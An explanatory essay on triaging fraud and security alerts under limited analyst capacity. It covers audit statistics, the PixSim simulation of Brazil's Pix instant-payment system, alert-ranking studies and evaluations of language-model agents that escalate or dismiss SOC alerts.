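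Even a calibrated score can leave a high-risk group below the review threshold, because calibration holds only on average. Suppose 10,000 payments score 0.01 and 100 of them are fraudulent, as the score implies. If 80 of those frauds are among 200 payments to one new merchant, payments to that merchant have a 40% chance of being fraudulent. The model gives them the same score as the rest because its data don't distinguish that merchant from others.

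Some cases are harmful only in combination. A €2 charge with a 30% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €0.60, too little to justify a €10 review. If one group is behind 10,000 such charges, the expected loss is €6,000, and an analyst who opened a few of them might stop them all. The cost rule gives the right answer here only if the company applies it to the whole group, so the software has to add up risk by account, device or recipient before comparing the total with a threshold. It will still miss connections that its designers didn't anticipate.

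Models also go out of date, a problem known as drift. Leitão and colleagues list several causes, including new trends in the data and changes in the reviewers' own behaviour. When the cut-off is set by how many cases staff can review, more fraud can get through even if the fraud hasn't changed. If honest customers make large, unusual purchases in December, their payments move up the risk ranking and push out frauds that analysts would have reviewed in November.

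Fraudsters who learn roughly where a fixed cut-off lies have a reason to stay below it, so the frauds that reviewers see become less typical of all fraud. Reviewing some cases at random weakens this incentive because no payment is then certain to escape review.

### Errors that nobody records

These failures would be easier to correct if someone recorded them. A review shows whether a case was bad, but a case that the software releases may never get a label. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects blocked payments, since a purchase that never went through can't turn out to be fraudulent. The problem is milder for card fraud, because customers often report charges they don't recognise, and worse for money laundering, because usually no customer has a reason to complain.

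Selective labels make some mistakes permanent. Suppose the software makes the wrong decision on 10% of payments of a certain type. Analysts review five payments of this type and find no errors, which has a 59% chance. If the software then treats the type as safe and stops referring it, no further labels arrive and the estimated error rate stays at zero. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because the software keeps referring a type that it wrongly considers risky and analysts keep finding nothing wrong.

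Saketos and colleagues build this asymmetry into their algorithm. It assumes the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the labels so far, so it refers more cases when it has few labels. If each type's accuracy is clearly above or below the cut-off, the extra loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. This result assumes that the experts are always right. Lykouris and Weng study the same problem in content moderation and note that a congested queue delays labels as well as decisions. A busy team therefore takes longer to learn about a new kind of harmful post.

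### How many random audits are enough?

Random audits supply some of the missing labels. If the software's decisions have an error rate of e, the chance of finding no errors in n audits is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result. For small e, the answer is close to

e = 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound. After 300 clean audits, the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

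To show that fewer than 0.01% of released payments are fraudulent, the company needs to audit about 30,000 of them and find no fraud. At 36 reviews per analyst per day, this would take 833 analyst-days, or 83 working days for a team of ten. Even a 0.01% fraud rate would mean about 100 fraudulent payments a day.

The audits also have to find no fraud. With the company's original model, 100 of the 998,000 released payments were fraudulent, so the true rate was almost exactly 0.01%. A sample of 30,000 would contain three frauds on average and would have only a 5% chance of containing none. If the true rate were 0.001%, that chance would be 74%. A single fraud in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the company would then need about 47,000 audits.

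All this assumes that analysts recognise every fraud they open. If they recognise only half, the bound after a clean result doubles to 6 ÷ n.

The company can audit large or unusual payments more often and correct for this in its estimate by counting a payment with a one-in-100 chance of selection as 100 payments. The correction works only if every payment has a known chance of being selected that is above zero, which rules out below-threshold testing.

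### Old audits and current risk

Ten analysts take several months to finish 30,000 audits, so the oldest results are months old by the end. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) addresses this problem with a framework called freshness-constrained audit capacity, which allows software to approve or block payments without review only where recent random audits show that the risk is low enough.

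Deng first proves that past labels alone can't guarantee anything about current risk. Suppose the software approves 9,000 payments today and their true outcomes won't be known until next month. If fraud can change without limit, today's scores and all past audits are equally compatible with 9,000 honest payments and with 9,000 frauds, so no calculation from those data can distinguish the two.

An organisation therefore has to assume a limit on how fast the risk can change. The data on current scores can't supply this limit, because the scores may look the same while the fraud behind them changes. Deng adds the assumed change to the statistical uncertainty:

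upper bound from the audits + assumed change per period × average age of the labels ≤ permitted risk

Suppose the company permits a fraud rate of 2% among automatic approvals, and audits give an upper bound of 1.4%. If the rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day and the labels are ten days old on average, the upper bound for today is 1.9% and the company may automate. If the labels are 20 days old, the bound rises to 2.4%, which is over the limit. At 40 days, the assumed rise alone reaches 2%, so no number of audits is enough to permit automation.

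In each period, the procedure tests many possible thresholds, using only audits whose labels have arrived. It automatically approves payments in the widest range of low scores that meets the approval limit and blocks those in the widest range of high scores that meets a separate blocking limit. If the two ranges overlap, it turns off automatic blocking. Analysts decide all other payments and carry out the audits. In one example, 6,643 audits with 85 errors gave an upper bound of 1.906% on the error rate, just under a 2% limit. The software then approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approvals, for a total of 798 reviews.

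Deng tested the framework on three public datasets in time order. The results below assume no change in risk over time.

| Dataset | Permitted fraud rate among approvals | Share audited | Automated | Review workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline (card payments) | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ (Bitcoin transactions) | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

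The last two columns add up to more than 100% because analysts audit some of the automated cases. Both columns are averages, which hide peaks in workload. On the card data, the workload reached 100% in at least one period in twenty, so a team sized for 46% would sometimes face more than twice its capacity.

Auditing too few or too many cases increases the workload. On the online payments, with labels arriving after three days, people reviewed 27.0% of all payments when 5% of cases were audited. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. At 20% and 30%, the workload rose to 29.5% and 37.6%, because most cases that could be automated already were, and the extra audits only added to analysts' work. Slow labels make automation harder to justify. On the Bitcoin data, with 20% of cases audited, delaying labels by seven time steps cut automation from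 75.3% to 42.4%.

The amount of automation allowed depends heavily on how fast the risk is assumed to change. If the risk on the online payments can rise each day by 1% of the permitted rate, automation falls from 84.4% to 53.0%. At 2.5% a day, it falls to 5.4%. Assuming too little change is dangerous, as Deng showed in a simulation where the true risk was slightly above the limit. When the assumed rate of change was correct, the procedure wrongly allowed automation in at most about 4% of runs. The figure reached 61% when the assumed rate was half the correct one, and was nearly 100% when no change was assumed.

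The value of the extra caution is less clear. Deng also tested fixed thresholds, set once from earlier audits. They needed less review than the new framework on two of the three datasets and kept the average fraud rate among approvals within the limit on all three. An organisation that adopts the framework mainly gains protection against changes that these datasets may not contain.

Deng simulated the audits by hiding the known labels of transactions and revealing a random sample after a delay, so no analyst reviewed anything and every audit was correct. The limits were also loose for two of the datasets. About 3.7% of the online payments in the test period were fraudulent, so a 2% limit was a real restriction there, but a company where 0.05% of transactions are fraudulent could meet it by approving everything. When Deng applied a 0.1% limit to all three datasets, automation fell to zero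 on the online payments and to 3.4% on the Bitcoin data.

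## Simulations of review by a limited team

In a working fraud team, the threshold and the queue affect each other. Formulas can handle each separately, but the combination soon becomes too complicated, so researchers simulate it. They generate artificial payments, send them through a set of rules and count the frauds that succeed. The results are only as realistic as the behaviour the researchers program in.

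In September 2026, Bashir Zeimarani and three colleagues in Brazil released *PixSim*, a simulator of Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. It appears to be the first public simulator to combine irreversible payments with a limited team of analysts.

### Pix and its recovery scheme

Brazil's central bank launched Pix in November 2020. In 2025 it carried 5.94 billion transfers a month, averaging 414 reais each. A normal transfer settles within seconds, and the paying bank can't reverse it.

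A bank that suspects fraud may hold a transfer before completing it. Banco Central do Brasil's *Manual de Tempos do Pix* allows a hold of up to 30 minutes between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. on working days, and up to 60 minutes at other times. The bank must notify the customer and let her cancel the transfer during the hold. The manual's rule on holds sets the maximum time but does not specify what happens when it runs out. *PixSim* interprets the regulations to mean that the transfer then goes through, so its simulation releases the money when an alert expires.

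Preventing fraud matters because victims rarely get their money back. They can contest a transfer through the MED (*Mecanismo Especial de Devolução*, or special return mechanism). The receiving bank freezes whatever is left in the account and returns it if the claim succeeds. In 2025 the MED returned 9% of the value of accepted claims. According to Exame's *Como funcionam as novas regras do Pix para devolver dinheiro?* (2026), the MED's main weakness was that banks could block money only in the first account that received it.

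Criminals empty that account quickly by passing the money through "mules", people whose accounts they use to move it. In a training case from the central bank, mules forwarded the money of five victims two to four minutes after receiving it, and 863,000 reais went through four steps in under five hours. Under Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*, a receiving bank can also freeze a suspicious incoming payment for up to 72 hours, even if no one has complained.

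The central bank has since changed the scheme so that banks can follow the money into later accounts. Gualter (2026) reports in *Versão 2.0 do mecanismo de devolução do PIX é obrigatória* that the new version became compulsory on 2 February 2026, but banks faced no penalties for missing that date until 10 May. Tracing through several layers of accounts has operated since 11 May, according to a central bank statement in TNOnline's *BC deve lançar versão 2.0 do Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2026).

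### An artificial Pix

*PixSim* has 1.08 million accounts, which make about 36 million transfers in 30 days. In about one transfer in 18,000, the victim reports fraud and the banks accept the report. A statistical model scores every transfer using only what the paying bank would know, such as the amount, the customer's past payments and a central directory's data on the receiving account.

The simulated analysts review the oldest alert first and take a median of 6 minutes on each. Of the transfers they review, they refuse 85% of those made by a criminal who has taken over the customer's account, but only 55% of those a criminal has tricked the customer into making, because the customer authorised the payment. They also refuse 3% of honest transfers.

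The researchers adjusted four parameters until a small version of the model matched the central bank's statistics for 2025, such as the share of contested money that banks returned in full. They then ran the model at full size without further changes, and the MED returned 9.6% of contested value, compared with 9.0% in reality. The model did worse under the changed rules of February to April 2026, when its recovery rate rose to 11.4% and the real one rose to 14.2%. The researchers reported this misfit and didn't adjust the model to hide it. During those months, banks were adopting the new procedures at their own pace, and successful claims became fewer and larger, which a simulator with a fixed pattern of fraud can't reproduce.

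This calibration covers payments and recovery but not the analysts' speed or accuracy. No public source gives either, so the researchers assumed both, and all the staffing results depend on those assumptions.

The main experiments compared four rules:

- no intervention, which lets every transfer through
- an alert budget, which sends transfers above a fixed score to analysts, up to an hourly maximum
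- a fixed rule, which has an alert threshold and a higher threshold above which the software blocks transfers without review
- a queue-aware rule, which raises the alert threshold as the queue gets longer and never blocks a transfer without review.

A random seed, the number that starts each run, determines the accounts, payments and frauds in one artificial world. The researchers tried every rule in the same worlds and compared the results within each world, so no rule had easier frauds to spot than another. The main comparison used 20 worlds. In each, they trained the scoring model on the first 10 days and tested the rules on the next 20, with an average of 3.25 million reais of victims' money at stake.

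### Six analysts and three

With no intervention, victims in *PixSim* lost 78.5% of this money for good. Precautionary freezes saved 15% and the MED recovered 6.5%. The researchers project that tracing money through later accounts would only reduce the loss to 61 to 72% if no bank stopped transfers in advance.

The researchers set the alert threshold so that it produced enough work for about five analysts, and gave the standard team six. Victims lost 41% of their money under the alert budget, 22% under the queue-aware rule and 12% under the fixed rule. The fixed rule did best because it blocked the highest-scoring transfers without using analysts' time.

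Those results assume that more analysts work when more transfers arrive. With the same number of hours spread evenly over day and night, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired, compared with 2% under the demand-based rota, and the share of money lost was 27% instead of 12%. Matching the rota to demand therefore prevented more than half of the losses without extra hours or better software. A bank that already plans its shifts around demand has less to gain.

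With only three analysts, the fixed rule no longer had an advantage. Victims lost 32% of their money under the fixed rule and 31% under the queue-aware rule, a difference well within the random variation between worlds. Halving the team shifted the difference between the rules by 10.6 percentage points in favour of the queue-aware rule, and the shift favoured that rule in all 20 worlds.

The fixed rule kept sending alerts to a team that couldn't handle them, and 77% expired, compared with 12% under the queue-aware rule. Three analysts can do about three fifths of the work of five, so one might have expected only 40% of the alerts to expire under the fixed rule. Much of the excess probably comes from taking the oldest alert first, because an overloaded team then opens alerts that are about to expire. Many expire during the review, which wastes the time spent on them.

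The near-tie in losses also hides a difference that matters to an individual bank. The simulation applies each rule to every transfer in the country, including those that mules send on. If a rule stops a mule's transfer, the victim's money is still in the mule's account when the MED block arrives, and it doesn't count as lost. A bank that adopts a rule alone can't rely on other banks to do this. It should look at the share of victims' money that the rule stops before it leaves the victim's account:

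| Analysts | Fixed rule | Queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57% | 52% |
| 3 | 24% | 40% |

By this measure, the queue-aware rule is clearly better for a short-staffed bank.

The comparison mixes two features, automatic blocking and accounting for the queue. The fixed rule has only the first, and the queue-aware rule has only the second. The researchers didn't test a rule with both. With good scores, such a rule might beat either one, since automatic blocking helped most when analysts were plentiful and accounting for the queue helped when they were scarce.

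### An apparent reversal at four analysts

The researchers also tried teams of four and five analysts in ten of the worlds to find where the fixed rule loses its advantage. The table shows these results alongside those for three and six analysts in the same ten worlds, so the figures for three and six differ slightly from the 20-world averages above.

| Analysts | Money lost, fixed rule | Money lost, queue-aware rule | Alerts expired, fixed rule | Alerts expired, queue-aware rule |
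|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13.1% | 22.0% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 22.4% | 19.0% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 29.0% | 24.4% | 58.7% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 31.9% | 77.2% | 11.7% |

With four analysts, the fixed rule lost 4.6 percentage points more than the queue-aware rule (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.2). The evidence that the queue-aware rule is better for a team of this size is weaker than it appears, because the researchers looked at several team sizes and singled out the one where that rule had its largest advantage, which favours results inflated by chance.

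*PixSim* retested the reversal in ten other worlds that it had not yet used with four analysts. Before the runs, it set the rule that the reversal would count as confirmed only if the whole confidence interval was above zero. The new gap was 1.7 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 5.1, so the test failed. Pooling all 20 worlds gives a gap of 3.1 points and an interval above zero, but half of those worlds had suggested the reversal in the first place. *PixSim* therefore supports the weaker conclusion that the fixed rule's advantage shrinks as the team gets smaller and is gone by three or four analysts. It provides no good evidence that the advantage turns into a disadvantage in total losses.

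The exact crossing point would have little practical value anyway, because it depends on the assumption that each review takes 6 minutes. If analysts were slower, the crossing would presumably occur at a larger team size.

### When the fraud scores are poor

All these results rely on a very good scoring model. A common measure of a model's quality is AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen fraud higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The standard model in *PixSim* reached about 0.95 on transfers not used in its training.

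The researchers added random noise to make the scores less accurate. At an AUC of 0.82, victims lost 57% of their money under the fixed rule, still about a quarter less than with no intervention. At 0.70, the rule failed because so many honest transfers received the highest possible score that the blocking threshold rose to that score, and the software blocked every transfer that had it. It blocked about 423,000 honest transfers in 20 days, nearly 2% of all transfers. With the standard scores, the software had wrongly blocked about 43, and analysts had wrongly refused another 361.

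The researchers assumed that each wrongly refused transfer does harm worth 50 reais plus 2% of its amount. On that assumption, fraud losses and false blocks together came to 7.8 times the money that victims had at stake. Fraud losses alone were slightly lower than at an AUC of 0.82, so someone who looked only at them would have missed the problem.

The queue-aware rule failed sooner, at an AUC of about 0.87. Its alert threshold was capped at 0.999, and so many transfers scored above this that the queue filled up even at the cap. As a result, 99% of the alerts expired before analysts reviewed them, and victims lost 75% of their money, almost as much as with no intervention. A variant that sends a set share of each hour's highest scores to review still worked at an AUC of 0.82 but failed at 0.70. With the standard scores, it did 1.2 percentage points worse than the original queue-aware rule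 with six analysts and 8.5 points worse with three.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee good results either. Removing the directory's statistics on how many payments the receiving account had settled raised the AUC to 0.99, but the share of victims' money that the fixed rule blocked or sent to review fell from 88% to 43%. AUC measures how well a model ranks all transfers, while a review team sees only the top of the ranking. Under the queue-aware rule, for example, about 900 of more than a million transfers a day became alerts. A model can rank the other million almost perfectly and still put too many honest payments in the top 900.

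The 12% loss under the fixed rule is not a forecast for Pix, because no public figure shows how good Brazilian banks' own scores are or how much fraud the banks stop before settlement. The researchers consider their loss figures optimistic. One reason to doubt these figures is that about 40% of simulated victims pay an account that already has a fraud marker, and nobody has published a real figure to compare with this.

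### Criminals and mules

The simulated criminals don't react to the rules. Some mules stop working after a block and others replace them, and in one experiment the types of fraud change over 90 days, but none of this depends on which rule the banks use. Real criminals might flood the queue with decoys or send transfers when analysts are busiest, and a fixed threshold would be especially vulnerable to this.

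A sudden rise in fraud can do similar damage even if the fraudsters use no clever tactics. The researchers ran *PixSim* with five times as much fraud but the same six analysts and settings. Each rule stopped only 9 to 16% of victims' money before it left their accounts, and total losses rose to between 37 and 59%. They didn't test a larger team.

The simulated mules are another weak point because they do little except receive money and pass it on, which makes them easier to recognise than real ones. In a smaller test, the researchers gave the mules the balances and activity of ordinary customers. The MED then recovered 79% of contested money, compared with 9% in reality, because victims could be repaid from the mules' own balances. Real mules may be active but keep little money in their accounts, and neither version represents that. A better model could substantially change the figures for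 money stopped in mules' accounts.

### When analysts overrule the software

The analysts in *PixSim* make mistakes, but reviewing an alert is still better than letting it expire, because expiry releases the money. In a system with the opposite default, more review can let more attacks through. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models a SOC that works this way. If no analyst is available, the software acts on the alert by itself, for example by cutting off a suspicious computer. If an analyst reviews the alert, the SOC acts only if she agrees that it is an attack.

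Three detectors watch the network, the individual computers and the industrial equipment. Together they flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they review and mistake 5% of the false alarms for attacks. If they review a share r of all alerts, chosen at random, then

attacks acted on = 0.984 × (1 − 0.10 × r)

harmless events acted on = 0.143 × (1 − 0.95 × r)

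As r rises from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.126 to 0.007, but the detection rate also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885. Without the analysts, the software would have acted on every attack that they wrongly dismiss.

Whether full review is worthwhile depends on how harmful unnecessary actions are compared with missed attacks. In the model, 2% of events are attacks. Out of 1,000 events, full review prevents about 117 unnecessary actions and lets through about 1.7 more attacks, or roughly one extra attack for every 68 unnecessary actions avoided. A SOC may prefer to let its software act without review if the software only makes people sign in again, but will probably want review if the software can shut down a refinery.

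The two formulas that Aljumaily and colleagues give don't support their conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Both rates are linear in r, so if each mistake and each review has a fixed cost, the best choice is to review everything or nothing, except when the costs balance exactly. A middle value could be best if analysts chose which alerts to review instead of taking them at random, for example by reviewing the doubtful ones and leaving the most certain ones to the software.

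The model also assumes that the software's actions always work and that an attacker can't exploit them. If automatic action stopped only 85% of the attacks it was meant to stop, while analyst-approved actions always worked, full review would improve detection as well as reduce false alarms. The figures come from calculations with illustrative values, not from a working SOC.

### Sending fewer cases to a tired reviewer

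In both of these models, analysts are as accurate at the end of a shift as at the start. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) let accuracy vary in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, decides whether software or a person should classify each case, based partly on how many cases the person has already done.

The simulated reviewer improves during a short warm-up, then gets worse, slowly at first and then quickly, before levelling off at a minimum. In one set of tests, accuracy starts at 70 to 90%, peaks at 80 to 100% and can fall to between 40 and 50%. Only cases the reviewer handles add to her fatigue, so sending her an easy case makes her slightly less accurate on a difficult one later.

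FALCON learns to manage reviewer fatigue through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a reward for each correct decision. It trains on long sequences of cases with many different simulated reviewers, and it incurs a penalty when it sends a reviewer more or fewer cases than an agreed range allows. The resulting policy sends difficult cases to the reviewer while she is fresh and relies more on the software as she tires.

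Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four collections of images, including photographs of objects and slides of colon tissue. They averaged each method's accuracy across the whole range from all-human to all-software decisions. FALCON had the highest average on all four collections, with 74.0% against 71.0% for the next best method on the object photographs and 84.1% against 83.2% on the tissue slides.

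The benefit was larger when the reviewer tired. On the object photographs, FALCON beat the best alternative by about 2.5 percentage points with a reviewer who stayed accurate and by about 4 points with one who tired rapidly, without being retrained for either. With the reviewer who stayed accurate, sharing the work between the reviewer and the model was no better than giving it all to one of them.

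All reviewers in these tests were simulated. In a published study of mammogram reading, the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. As a check, the researchers applied the same decline to their simulated reviewer of tissue slides, and FALCON still did best. This check makes the fatigue curve more plausible, but it doesn't show how a real person would react to software that sends her fewer cases as the day goes on. She might lose concentration while waiting, or recover during the gaps, whereas the simulated reviewer can recover only overnight.

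The simulation may also make the reviewer more useful than she would be in practice. Her chance of a mistake depends on how tired she is but not on the image, so she does as well on images that are hard for the software as on easy ones. A payment that a fraud model scores as ordinary may well look ordinary to an analyst too, in which case handing it over would gain less. FALCON's reward would also need to change for fraud work, because it counts every correct decision equally. If one transfer in 18,000 is fraudulent, software that approves everything is right more than 99.99% of the time.

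## Tests on recorded security alerts

Some tests use alerts recorded from working detection software instead of the invented cases used in simulations. Researchers usually attack a network themselves and record the alerts, so they know which are real (caused by the attack) and which are false alarms from ordinary activity. They then rank or filter the alerts by some rule and count how many real ones a team with limited time would have seen. Analysts take no part, so the results show how well a rule chooses alerts but not how well people review them.

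### Five signs of an attack

Many SOCs probably rank alerts by severity, such as "medium" or "critical", which whoever writes each detection rule sets in advance. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), earlier surveys of the field consider severity alone inadequate. Risk-based alerting, which users of the log-analysis software Splunk have promoted since 2018, is also based on other events on the same computer. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but together on one machine in one day they suggest malware.

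Companies that adopted risk-based alerting have reported large gains, in one case 80% fewer alerts. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, found no systematic evaluation supporting such reports and did one themselves. They tested five hypotheses about what distinguishes real alerts from false ones. They turned each hypothesis into a formula that scores every alert from 0 to 1, and used a weighted average of the five scores for the combined ranking.

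The table gives each ranking's average AUROC over eight datasets, using the best time window for each hypothesis. AUROC, also called AUC, is the chance here that a real alert ranks above a false one.

| Hypothesis | An alert is more likely to be real if | Mean AUROC | Datasets above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | its rule has a high severity level | 0.72 | 6 of 8 |
| Accumulation | many alerts occur on the same computer within a minute | 0.81 | 7 of 8 |
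| Variety | many different rules fire on the same computer within an hour | 0.87 | 8 of 8 |
| Rarity | its type seldom occurs within a day | 0.48 | 3 of 8 |
| Aperiodicity | its type doesn't recur on a regular schedule | 0.57 | 5 of 8 |
| All five combined | | 0.92 | 8 of 8 |

The datasets each contain between 170 and about 23,000 alerts and come from five environments. Four were test networks with simulated users. The fifth was the live network of a business-software company, where the researchers staged an attack while real customers were working. The network's 44 servers produced 15,060 alerts in less than six days, and the attack caused 1,866 of them.

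Ranking by rarity failed because a rare attack can set off very common alerts. In one dataset, 62% of the alerts recorded successful email logins, all harmless, and 31% were web-server errors that the attacker caused in two short bursts. The ranking put these alerts almost exactly in reverse order, with an AUROC of 0.07.

To avoid fitting the weights to the test data, Uetz and colleagues ranked each dataset with the average of the weights that had worked best on the other seven. Variety had the largest share, at about 44%. This check is weaker than it looks, because six of the datasets form three pairs, and each pair records the same attack with two detection tools. Each dataset in a pair therefore helped set the weights for the other. The results on the two unpaired datasets, one of which came from the live company network, are more convincing. The combined ranking scored 1.00 on both after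 rounding.

### Reviewing the top tenth

Suppose a team has time to review only the top 10% of its alerts. Uetz and colleagues worked this out for the two datasets with the smallest share of real alerts:

| Dataset | Real alerts | False alerts | Real alerts found, combined ranking | Real alerts found, severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS Suricata | 44 | 9,142 | 43 | 28.6 |
| DEDALE Sigma | 51 | 1,768 | 50 | 7.7 |

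Many alerts share a severity level and their order within it is arbitrary, so the figures for severity are averages. In the second dataset, a random tenth of the alerts would have contained about five real ones, so sorting by severity was only slightly better than chance.

With the same cut-off in the second dataset, one ranking misses a single real alert and the other misses about 43. Severity, the weaker score, had an AUROC of 0.53 in this dataset, so the average real alert had about 47% of the false ones ahead of it in the queue. The loss therefore depends on what the score measures as well as on the cut-off, but the threshold rules of decision theory deal only with the cut-off. Hiring more analysts would be an expensive way to make up for a poor score.

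Even with the good ranking, analysts who reviewed the top tenth of alerts in the first dataset would open about 919 alerts, with about 20 false ones for each real one.

These figures also overstate the practical difference between the rankings, because they count alerts while a SOC needs to find attacks. Each recording contains a single attack with several steps. An analyst who opened any of the eight real alerts that the severity ranking put near the top might have discovered the whole intrusion. Finding 43 of 44 alerts instead of 29 may not affect whether the team notices the attack, though it could help them notice it earlier and see how far the attacker got.

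### The half-hour wait

The best ranking takes half an hour to finalize. To score an alert for variety, the software counts the different rules that fire on the same computer from half an hour before the alert to half an hour after it. An alert about the 03:12 sign-in in the opening example would get its final rank only at 03:42, and the intruder would keep copying files in the meantime. The same wait would use up the whole daytime hold window for an instant payment in Brazil.

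Uetz and colleagues also tested a version that uses only earlier alerts, so it can rank a new alert immediately. Its mean AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.92 for the version that waits and 0.72 for ranking by severity, which also needs no waiting. On DEDALE, its AUROC was 0.60, down from 1.00 for the version that waits. An attack's first alerts have few others before them, so a score based only on earlier alerts tends to rank them low.

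The researchers call this loss manageable, and for some networks it is. On the live company network, the instant ranking still scored 1.00. It did worse than severity on four datasets, but each covers less than two hours, which gives the software little history to use. A SOC could also rank every alert on arrival and again half an hour later, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

Later activity also helped in a second test. Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation*, ranked alerts from two recorded datasets after adding the chain of events that led to each alert. This raised the share of real alerts in the top five by up to 75 percentage points over simpler methods on one dataset and up to 28.6 on the other. On one dataset, adding information about how the activity continues over the next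 40 minutes moved real alerts from an average position of 22.0 to 8.5. The benefit varied with how far ahead this information extended, so more context did not always improve the ranking.

### Language models as first-line reviewers

Ranking alerts leaves every decision to people. Some organisations now let a language model close alerts by itself, so analysts see only the ones it escalates. Wrongly closing an alert is a more serious mistake than wrongly escalating one, because people may never check a closed alert.

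*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them real, from a recorded four-day attack on a test network. An agent had to escalate or dismiss each alert, and could first search the network's logs and other alerts.

One alert recorded a successful login to an employee's email account. The agent searched the records and found seven logins to the account from one internal address within three minutes. A script using a stolen password could produce this pattern, but so could a mail program that keeps reconnecting. The records contained no failed attempts and no logins from outside, and the right decision was to dismiss the alert.

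The researchers compared five common ways of organising such an investigation, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. They then built their own system, AIDA, with the same model. In AIDA, one agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision. A second looks for flaws in the proposal without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A third makes the final decision and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The table shows AIDA alongside three of the five ways.

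| Approach | Real alerts missed | Alerts sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| One short investigation | 40.4% | 10.8% |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 54.2% | 8.5% |
| Investigation, then checking its own answer | 70.2% | 10.9% |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 18.4% |

The two columns mean little separately, because software that dismissed every alert would send nothing to people but miss every attack. The majority vote left analysts with the least work but missed over half of the real alerts. The single investigation and the self-checking one sent almost the same number of alerts to people, 135 and 136, but the first missed 91 real alerts and the second missed 158.

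AIDA's larger workload was almost unavoidable. Real alerts made up 18.0% of the sample, so any system that caught them all had to send at least that share to people. AIDA sent 230 alerts, and only 12 of them were false.

It took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with 1.6 to 10.7 cents for the other approaches. Processing 5,000 alerts a day would cost about $545 a day, and the organisation can run many copies at once to prevent a queue. Uetz and colleagues' ranking software processed 413 alerts a second on one thread of a desktop computer.

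### Simple rules on the same alerts

Two of Uetz and colleagues' datasets come from the same recorded attack that Tsegai and colleagues used, and the combined ranking had an AUROC of 0.98 on one and 0.99 on the other. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 real alerts and none of the false ones. Software that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed 2.2% of real alerts and sent 17.6% of all alerts to people. Both figures are better than AIDA's.

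Nobody could have picked those two rules without knowing the answers, but the example shows that a high score on this recording doesn't require much skill at investigation. Tsegai and colleagues compared AIDA only with other language-model systems, so its advantage over a cheap ranking is unknown. Uetz and colleagues argue that anyone proposing a more expensive method should make that comparison.

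*CT0* (2026), which describes a language model for security work, includes a test on 1.59 million alerts from the same collection of recordings. The alerts were sorted into groups, and only a quarter of the groups could be reviewed. Ranking the groups by simple counts kept 42.4% of those that belonged to an attack. The language model kept 6.0%, compared with about 25% expected from a random selection. The model received only a limited description of each group, so the result may be due more to the input than to the model's judgement.

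Tsegai and colleagues traced many of the missed alerts to searches that returned nothing. In one common approach, the agent dismissed 98.6% of real alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to check its own answer usually made the results worse. In the self-checking approach, it changed 157 decisions, 25 from wrong to right and 132 from right to wrong.

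AIDA's debate between agents probably explains little of its success in catching attacks. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught 50 of the 54 real ones, the same number as the full system. Its instructions state that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm and that an empty search doesn't prove an alert harmless. The researchers adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same attack, which may have improved its results on that attack. But AIDA also did well on a recording of a different attack, catching 19 of the 20 real alerts among 337.

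### Reporting half the result

Not every test reports both missed attacks and workload. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) used records of investigations at working SOCs, which makes their data more realistic than most. Several of the researchers work for a security vendor. Their team of agents had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, against 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but took a median of 152 seconds per alert instead of 45.

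They report an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, but no missed-attack rate. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, so a system could get that score by catching every such alert but raising many false alarms, or by missing about a third of such alerts but raising almost no false alarms. A bank or hospital choosing a system would need to know which it does.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) counted errors on real and false alerts separately, using 135 recorded alerts. OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised 52 of the 55 real alerts and all 80 false ones, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised 54 real alerts and 73 false ones. Both did much better than GPT-4.1 did in the common approaches, but their task was easier because each agent was given the relevant network recording instead of having to find it.

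The sample is also too small to predict the workload in a real SOC. GPT-5 made no errors on 80 false alerts, but its true error rate on such alerts could still be as high as 3.75%, by the same 3 ÷ n rule that applies to random audits. At that rate, a SOC with 10,000 false alerts a day might have to review 375 of them.

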